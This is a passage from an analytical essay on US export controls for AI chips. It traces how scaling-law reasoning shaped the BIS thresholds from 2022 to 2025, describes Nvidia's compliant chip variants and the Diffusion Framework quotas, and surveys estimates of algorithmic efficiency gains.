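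Also in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called leadership in chips critical to American leadership in AI. Congress had set up the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. It recommended that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in chips. Khan had dated the fourth-newest generation as five years old, which makes two generations roughly three years. At the pace of improvement between the P100 and the H100, a lead that long would provide about four times as much computation per dollar.

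NSCAI wanted export controls to keep sensitive equipment from competitors and to slow the growth of those competitors' own industries. It also called the existing controls imperfect tools for a competition over AI, because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes and the American and Chinese technology industries depended heavily on each other.

### A forecast that the money would run out

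The case for chip controls assumes that frontier compute keeps growing. If it levelled off, a country limited to older chips could gradually accumulate enough of them to match it. People had doubted the trend from the start. In July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) described the growth rate as astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued.

In January 2022 CSET published a much more detailed study, also called *AI and Compute*. It found that if the 3.4-month doubling time continued, a single leading model would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

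The researchers expected chips to run out before money did. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and thought this figure was probably too high. Even with that many chips, if the trend continued, a single model would need all the world's data-centre chips for three years by the end of 2025. They also thought growth had already begun to slow. Nvidia had projected the cost of training a trillion-parameter model, but that model would have been a year behind the trend even if it had been released in October 2021.

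For a more realistic estimate, the researchers used the scaling formulas of 2020. As a guess at GPT-4, they assumed a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. The formulas implied that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost more than $2 billion, which they considered well within the means of a state. Those chips would be only about 0.2 per cent of a year's supply to data centres. The researchers did not discuss it, but this is a problem for a policy of denying access to chips, because one very large training run needs only a tiny share of the chips in circulation.

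Better methods would not fully replace the lost growth. By 2018 developers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute, but over the same period the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. The researchers still expected progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They advised the government to train AI researchers and attract more from abroad.

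CSET was right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but it was too pessimistic about budgets. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use more than 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times the actual scale of roughly 10²⁶. The actual figure is still some 300 times GPT-3's, and more than twice what CSET had guessed for GPT-4, because companies kept spending more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade. Frontier compute therefore kept moving further out of reach for anyone limited to the chips of 2022, although it grew about 2.6-fold a year rather than tenfold.

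### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. Because advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

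Sullivan also drew on that year's sanctions against Russia. In his view, they had shown that besides preventing the transfer of technology, export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in battle.

Two weeks later his colleague Tarun Chhabra explained how the administration chose what to restrict. In the conversation transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he repeated that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and spoke of extending an "absolute advantage". The government looked for technologies that were hard for China to reproduce, because restricting something a rival could quickly copy made no sense. Chip-making equipment met this test especially well. Blocking American sales also made little sense if a foreign company would take over the market. Chhabra treated these two points, the third and fourth premises of the argument, as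 conditions a technology had to meet before the government restricted it.

The October controls followed a week later. In an influential early analysis, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote that the full policy blocked four things at once: the best AI chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for making them, and the components from which China might build its own equipment. He called it "strangling with an intent to kill". Critics who had seen only the first restrictions on Nvidia and AMD, disclosed in September, had argued that the United States was handing Chinese chip designers the customers they needed to improve. Allen agreed that this would have been true if the government had stopped at those restrictions.

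Allen expected officials to keep the performance limit fixed while chips elsewhere improved. On the estimate above, staying two generations ahead keeps the advantage at about fourfold in computation per dollar. If a country is instead limited to the chips of a single year while everyone else improves at the P100-to-H100 pace, the advantage grows to about tenfold after five years and more than a hundredfold after ten. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the country never improves its own chips or smuggles in better ones. Allen worried about enforcement, because Chinese companies could still buy chips for data centres abroad and smuggle some of them home, and BIS had received little extra money to stop them.

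Allen also explained why the ban covered civilian buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres obtained them through shell companies and built new supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to commercial technology. According to Allen, the Biden administration therefore concluded that it could keep chips from the military only by ending sales to the whole country.

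### The reasons officials gave

None of this required scaling laws, and officials did not cite them when they explained the controls. The statement of reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October rule itself, concerns three uses of computing:

- **Military operations.** China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan logistics and improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming.
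- **Weapons design.** Supercomputers improved the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles.
- **Surveillance.** AI tools that process huge amounts of data were helping the authorities monitor and track citizens.

AI is therefore prominent in the official case, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted China's plan to lead the world in it by 2030. But the case includes no claim about how a model's ability depends on the compute used to train it. The BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), has the same emphasis. In it, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, mentioned supercomputing, surveillance and military modernisation.

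Much of this concern predated large language models. BIS had restricted four Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2015 because it believed their machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives. In the new rule, it defined supercomputers partly by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Physical simulations commonly need that precision, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

Sullivan's speech is somewhat closer to the research. He named computing hardware, algorithmic design and large datasets as the sources of progress, which are the three parts of Buchanan's triad. Allen noted that the October limits applied only to powerful chips with very fast connections between them, and he took this as an attempt to single out chips for the data centres that train and run large AI models. The rule's design therefore fits the scaling argument better than its stated reasons do. Officials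 probably knew the argument, because Buchanan worked in the White House, but the public documents do not show how much weight they gave it.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that the "original impetus" for the chip controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input to its national security, and that generative AI and large language models then changed how officials thought about what to restrict. He was recalling events from three years earlier, but his account agrees with the documents of 2022. By 2025 he spoke of sustaining an American lead at the frontier of AI. Scaling laws are much more relevant to that goal than to missile simulations.

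### Two later versions of the argument

By 2024 researchers had set out a more systematic case for controlling compute. Sastry and colleagues, a group that included several OpenAI staff, based it on four properties. Compute is excludable, meaning owners can keep others from using their chips, and its supply is concentrated, meaning few firms make them. These two properties support the third premise. Compute is also detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. And it is quantifiable, so governments can measure, report and verify amounts of it.

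They argued that these properties would let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules. A government could use them to deny chips to a rival, but they would also support an international register of chips, or subsidies for research that benefits the public.

They were cautious about how much restricting compute could achieve. Progress in algorithms and hardware weakens any fixed limit, and restrictions give buyers a reason to smuggle and rival countries a reason to build their own chip industry. They also warned that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military AI, need little compute. This is a problem for the official case of 2022, because a program that improves radar or jamming may run on chips well below any limit aimed at frontier models. Controls based on scaling laws could therefore hold back frontier models and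 still leave some of the military uses that BIS named unaffected.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, drew a stronger conclusion in 2025. They wrote that training compute and benchmark performance have a correlation of over 95 per cent, and that scaling laws have held over fifteen orders of magnitude. They argued that governments should therefore treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by licensing sales, recording where each chip is and carrying out inspections to catch smugglers. They compared the effect of compute on what an AI system can do to the effect of the quantity of fissile material on a bomb's yield.

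Their inference concerns "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Against a powerful rival they rely mainly on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. The distinction matters because the gaps in compute differ so much in size. Better methods are unlikely to make up for the many orders of magnitude between a terrorist group without a data centre and a leading laboratory, whereas a large country with a tenth of its rival's compute is short by just one.

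The correlation is poor evidence about a gap of that size. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variation in scores unexplained (1 − 0.95²). If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, the typical unexplained difference in scores equals the effect of a 2.4-fold change in compute. If the models are spread over fifteen, it equals the effect of about a 26-fold change, which is more than enough to hide a tenfold shortage.

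Nor does a scaling law determine how long a rival stays behind. Suppose two countries use the same methods and both multiply their training compute by *g* each year, but one always has a tenth as much as the other. The country with less compute reaches any given level later by

lag in years = ln 10 / ln *g*

The lag is one year at the tenfold annual growth that OpenAI reported in 2018, and 2.4 years at the slower growth since GPT-3, about 2.6-fold a year. The formula does not include the scaling law's exponent. If the country that is behind adds compute faster than its rival or finds better methods, it catches up, and the scaling law still holds. If controls slow the growth of its compute supply, as Allen expected, it falls further behind each year.

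The comparison with uranium also becomes less accurate over time. Better engineering can reduce the fissile material a bomb needs, but only to a minimum set by physics. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance has no known minimum and has fallen repeatedly, for example through the better division of compute behind Chinchilla. A limit on chips that puts a capability out of a country's reach one year may therefore fail to do so a few years later, even without smuggling.

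## 2022–January 2025: writing the argument into chip rules

Scaling laws describe whole training runs, but companies export chips. The compute of a run depends on its chips in this way:

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

The compute of a training run is *C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*, where *n* is the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the developer gets, and *t* the length of the run. The seller of a chip knows *s* from the data sheet, but usually can't tell how many chips the buyer already owns or how long a run will last. In October 2022 BIS therefore limited *s* and added a rough stand-in for *n*. By January 2025 it was limiting the product of *n* and *s* for entire countries, and using *C* to decide which models needed an export licence.

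The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to regulate large machines directly, by requiring a licence for many items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. According to one comment in a summary BIS later published, a Chinese operator could install a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it afterwards with parts from other suppliers. A limit on each chip is easier to enforce, because the seller can check it before shipping.

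### October 2022: speed and connections

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes (GB) per second with other chips (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*). The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. The Bureau also applied the same limits to chips that Chinese firms designed and foreign factories made, because such chips had ended up in military programmes.

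Both numbers closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the company's leading chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. It can exchange 600 GB per second with other chips. BIS seems to have set the thresholds to cover this chip.

The transfer rate was a proxy for the ability to build a large cluster. When thousands of chips train one model, each works on part of the model or part of the text, and they must combine their results at every step. If a step takes one second of arithmetic and one second of exchange that can't overlap, the chips sit idle half the time and *u* is halved. Slow connections therefore reduce what a developer gains from adding chips. The condition also exempted fast chips for gaming and design work, whose users don't need to link thousands of them.

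A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to avoid one. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip links cut to 400 GB per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and sold it as the H800. Both chips did the 16-bit arithmetic used in training as fast as the originals. They fell into a lower category, which Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* describes as chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or links of 150 GB per second. BIS required licences for chips in that category mainly when they were exported to Iran, Syria and North Korea. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 to ordinary Chinese companies without a licence, even though it was more than three times as fast as the restricted A100.

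The transfer rate was also a weak measure of cluster size. An A100 uses its 600 GB per second almost entirely to exchange data with other chips in the same server, which usually holds eight. Data travel between servers over a separate network at about a tenth of that speed, and the A800 and H800 could use the same networks as the A100 and H100. A developer with the slower chips had to divide the work more carefully within each server, but could still add as many servers as it could afford.

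### October 2023: speed and density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer-rate condition. It had concluded that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. Its stated reasons for the controls also moved closer to the scaling argument. In 2022 BIS had listed military uses of computing, and in the new rule it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons.

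BIS kept the speed limit of 4,800 and named the measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because each such step counts as two operations. It multiplies by bit length because a chip can often do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the product is the same either way. For the H100, the product is 989 × 16 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 at 8 bits, or about 15,800 in both cases.

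The other new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Without a density test, a designer could have split the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, which is under the TPP limit. The density test catches these chips because their density would still be 19.4. Splitting the design into ten would have put each chip below 1,600, the lowest TPP that the rule covers, but the buyer would then have had to connect ten times as many chips.

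The limits form two categories. A data-centre chip is in the higher category, and needs a licence, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip is in the lower category if its TPP is from 2,400 to 4,800 and its density is from 1.6 to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is from 3.2 to 5.92. Companies can sell these chips to China without a full licence if they notify BIS in advance and BIS does not object.

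The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China by disabling much of the H100's arithmetic capacity. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, which is 1 per cent below the limit of 2,400. The chip is as large as an H100, so its density is about 2.9, 9 per cent below the limit of 3.2 that applies at its TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
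|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

For training, the new limits were much stricter than the old ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days would need about 195,000 H20s to finish in the same time. The density limit works partly by making computation more expensive, because an H20 uses almost seven times as much advanced silicon as an H100 for the same amount of arithmetic. Khan's 2020 estimates followed the same logic, in which older technology made a training run more expensive rather than impossible.

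BIS had put much of the 2022 rule into force immediately. It told a company that wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. But the correction came late, and the transfer-rate condition gave those buyers about a year to buy A800s and H800s.

In 2023, BIS also closed some routes around the rule by extending it to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. It did not restrict remote access, although a commenter had warned that Chinese customers could run their work on rented computers abroad. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

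### Why the H20's memory escaped

The H20 has faster memory than the H100, and its chip-to-chip links are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Neither memory speed nor link speed counted towards the limits, because TPP measures arithmetic and BIS had stopped measuring link speed. The 2022 transfer-rate test had not counted connections to memory either.

That omission matters little for pretraining, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but a good deal for inference. To generate one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters must read all 70 GB from memory, but it does only about 140 billion operations. The H20's memory is fast enough for 57 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could handle about 2,100, so they are idle 97 per cent of the time. The H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast but generates only 48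 tokens per second because its memory is slower.

A chip that serves many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters again. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. The calculation ignores the memory traffic added by each user's own text, and that traffic favours the H20. A rule designed around training runs had therefore allowed a chip that was weak for training but competitive for some kinds of inference.

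In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It set the limit at 2 GB per second per square millimetre of a memory stack, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The preamble to BIS's later *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described HBM as critical to both training and inference at scale. The control applies to stacks sold separately, not to those packaged with a processor. It was therefore aimed at Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own AI chips and could no longer buy it openly from the three main suppliers. Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its memory attached until the government began to require a licence for it in April 2025.

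BIS also gave memory speed a small role in its other rules. From January 2025, when a company gave notice of a sale in the lower category, officials checked whether the chip's memory was faster than 1,000 GB per second. The H20's memory is four times that fast, but the chip's low TPP kept it out of the category.

### Training compute as a legal measure

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 was the first American rule to use training compute itself. It required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the two main thresholds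 correspond to projects of about the same scale. The order did not restrict training. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, BIS had used the same number in an export control. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS used training compute to identify the most advanced models because it judged compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

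BIS explained its reasoning briefly in the preamble. It wrote that evidence compiled by leading researchers shows that a model's performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute. It said researchers disagree about whether parameters or data matter more, which is recognisably the dispute between the 2020 scaling laws and Chinchilla. But they generally agree that, "given a fixed model architecture", more compute goes with better performance. BIS pointed out that developers act on this when they set a compute budget before training. It added that it would consider better measures if they appeared.

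This federal regulation contains almost the full scaling argument, and it settles a question that the 2022 documents left open. BIS explained that it had based its earlier controls on the danger of foreign armed forces getting even small numbers of advanced chips. It called limiting the size of clusters "a logical extension". So analysts had made the case from scaling laws since 2020, but officials did not set it out as the basis of a rule until 2025.

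Compute is a less reliable proxy for a model's ability when architectures differ, and a licensing officer has to compare models from laboratories with different methods. BIS acknowledged this when discussing open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It thought these models trailed the best closed ones partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same compute.

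BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. First, models trained with less compute were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Second, government experts expected the next generation, at 10²⁶ and above, to make activities such as weapons development significantly easier. The first reason could easily be checked against the market, but the second depended on forecasting what models would be able to do at a given amount of compute, which is much harder than forecasting loss.

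BIS also wrote that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips and related equipment. That claim is too strong if "advanced" means chips over the 2023 limits, since about 195,000 H20s could train such a model in a hundred days. The cost and difficulty would still have deterred most developers.

### From operations to quotas

The Framework also limited how many chips a country could buy. BIS divided the world into three groups, which *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compared to first class, coach and no ticket. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. Most countries were in the middle group, for which BIS set quotas in TPP. China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under the existing near-ban.

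The rule covered so many countries mainly because of China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rule's core purpose was to keep China from getting the compute needed for frontier models.

Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

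To compare these allowances with the 10²⁶ threshold, divide the TPP by 16, which gives trillions of 16-bit operations per second. The national quota then has a peak speed of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation this is 2.0 × 10¹⁹, and

10²⁶ / (2.0 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days

The same calculation for a single buyer gives 4.7 years. The table adds the allowances, separate from the national quotas, for companies that BIS had approved to run data centres in middle-group countries.

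| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one year's orders without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

The small-buyer limit is less strict than it looks because the allowance renewed every year. A company that bought 1,700 H100s each January and ran them all on the same job would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years and seven months, but by then its model would be far behind the frontier. Small orders did not count against the national quota, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), so 29 buyers using their full allowance could together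 have received nearly as many chips as the quota allowed. To track these orders, BIS required buyers to certify their yearly totals and sellers to report any shipment larger than about 200 H100s.

A country that put its whole quota into one data centre could have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in two months. BIS accepted this because it expected frontier models to be well past that level by 2027, and it wanted these countries to be able to train any model below the frontier. BIS could also double a country's quota if that country's government promised to protect the chips.

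BIS set the chip allowances for approved companies about twelve months, which it called one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. Under its schedule, the allowance tripled between early 2025 and early 2026, then grew 2.7-fold over the following year. If the largest clusters grew at the same pace, a company a year behind would have roughly a third as many chips as those clusters. By the Chinchilla formula, training with a third of the compute raises the reducible loss by about a fifth. BIS was therefore aiming for a modest but lasting disadvantage, and the plan depended on its forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow.

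American cloud companies could get a general approval to build abroad if they kept at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. BIS now also addressed remote access, requiring buyers in allied countries who used the new licence exception to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model above the threshold. The training threshold could therefore apply to rented computing power, which a limit on single chips cannot cover because a rented chip never crosses a border.

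### Objections to a fixed threshold

Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, told BIS that the threshold was based on a mistaken assumption that scaling up a model makes it dangerous. He argued that more compute does not necessarily produce harmful abilities. This is a fair criticism of the threshold as a measure of danger, because a scaling law predicts average performance and is a poor guide to any particular ability. BIS had also attached a presumption of denial to exports of models above the threshold outside the allied group, which is a heavy consequence even if BIS needed only a rough filter to decide which models officials should look at.

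A fixed threshold also misses models that reach the same performance with less compute, as Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024. A developer that halves the compute needed for a given ability can train an equally capable model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 1.8 × 10²⁶, which puts it below the rule's threshold of 10²⁶. By 2026 several frontier models were below that threshold. The rule also counted compute for fine-tuning and other later training but not for collecting and preparing training data, so compute used to have one model write training text for another might not have counted.

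Industry objected more to the breadth of the controls. BIS had said it was addressing only the starkest risks and leaving the vast majority of AI technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), called this "simply incorrect" and said that the licensing system and quotas covered many mainstream computing products regardless of how customers used them. Its members stood to lose sales, but the complaint has some merit, because every controlled chip counts toward a quota, whether the buyer uses it to train frontier models or to run a hospital's software. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Bureau of Industry and Security Framework for Artificial Intelligence* added that American developers need users around the world, because those users' usage data help improve the models.

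BIS allowed for change by planning to review the quotas every year and tying the model threshold to the best open-weight model. If matching that model on common benchmarks took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It left the technical judgement to the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

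This adjustment could only raise the threshold, or let it "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it. It kept BIS from controlling models when equally capable ones were already public. It could not account for better methods, which would have called for a lower threshold. The adjustment applied no matter who published the open model, so a strong release from a Chinese laboratory would have loosened the controls on American closed models.

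### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the Framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

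These objections concern the rule's cost and diplomatic effects. The administration did not dispute that training compute is a reasonable proxy for performance, and it kept the 2023 chip limits and the HBM controls. The presumption of denial for China lasted until January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review for certain chips.

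## 2023–2025: efficiency gains and the DeepSeek dispute

Chip limits cap a developer's compute, but the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, yet the newer model does far better on the MMLU benchmark. From this comparison, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given MMLU score falls two- to fivefold each year. Falling requirements became the main technical objection to chip controls, because a country that cannot buy more chips can wait for better methods, which cost almost nothing to copy once published. How much this weakens the controls depends on how fast the requirements fall and who benefits.

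### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They infer it from how much better models became than the added compute would explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models. About 231 of these came with everything the analysis needed: a publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. The researchers then took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and tokens count for more with each passing year:

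*L* = *A* / *N*ₑ^α + *B* / *D*ₑ^β

*N*ₑ = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*ₑ = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which developers got more out of each parameter and each token. The floor *E* is omitted because the data were insufficient to estimate it. Because compute is 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b* and doubles every ln 2 / (*a* + *b*) years.

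"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) compares about 90 versions of a scaling-law formula by how well each predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

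Rates like these would add up to a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though this is an extrapolation and no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for nearly three-fifths of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor lowered the predicted loss, averaging over the possible orders of adding them. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to compute and the remaining 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The measurements behind the main objection to controls therefore also support the first premise of the case for them.

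A newer estimate uses test scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between a model's capability and the test's difficulty, which let them put models that had never taken the same test on one scale. They then related capability to training compute *F*:

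capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute adds, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained all the models within a family by the same recipe. Their estimates of *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

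The weak point is *k*, the yearly efficiency gain, which is estimated from twelve models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Some of this progress credited to algorithms comes from better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and a small-scale experiment has since supported it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

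The table's last column shows how long shared methods would take, at each rate, to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years to offset a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.0 |
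| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 5.1 |

The narrow range in the last row covers only the noise in that experiment. Epoch AI also points out that the 2024 formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. This assumption is plainly false, and correcting it could lower the estimate severalfold. A fall of several times a year still looks likely, since quite different approaches give similar results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists one estimate of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of open models.

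### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) answered the objection in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a year before the DeepSeek dispute. A more efficient method lets more developers reach an existing level of performance, which they call the access effect. It also lets every developer achieve better performance with the compute it already has, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the most compute therefore tends to reach each new capability first, and others reach it later.

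Suppose two developers use the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. One trains with 10²⁵ FLOP every year and the other with a tenth of that. At the start, reaching a given capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Year | Compute the capability needs | Effective compute, large developer | Effective compute, small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
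| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The small developer gains the capability after 2.1 years. By then the large one has ten times the effective compute that the capability required.

In practice the large developer also buys more chips. If its compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the pace of the largest runs since GPT-3, while the small developer's stays frozen, then a capability that the large one reaches in year *t* comes to the small one after a further

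(ln 10 + *t* ln 2.6) / ln 3 = 2.1 + 0.87*t* years

The lag lengthens by about ten months every year, but stays at 1.1 years (ln 10 / ln 7.8) if the leader and the follower add compute at the same pace. On these assumptions, a one-off chip shortage matters much less than whether the follower's supply keeps growing.

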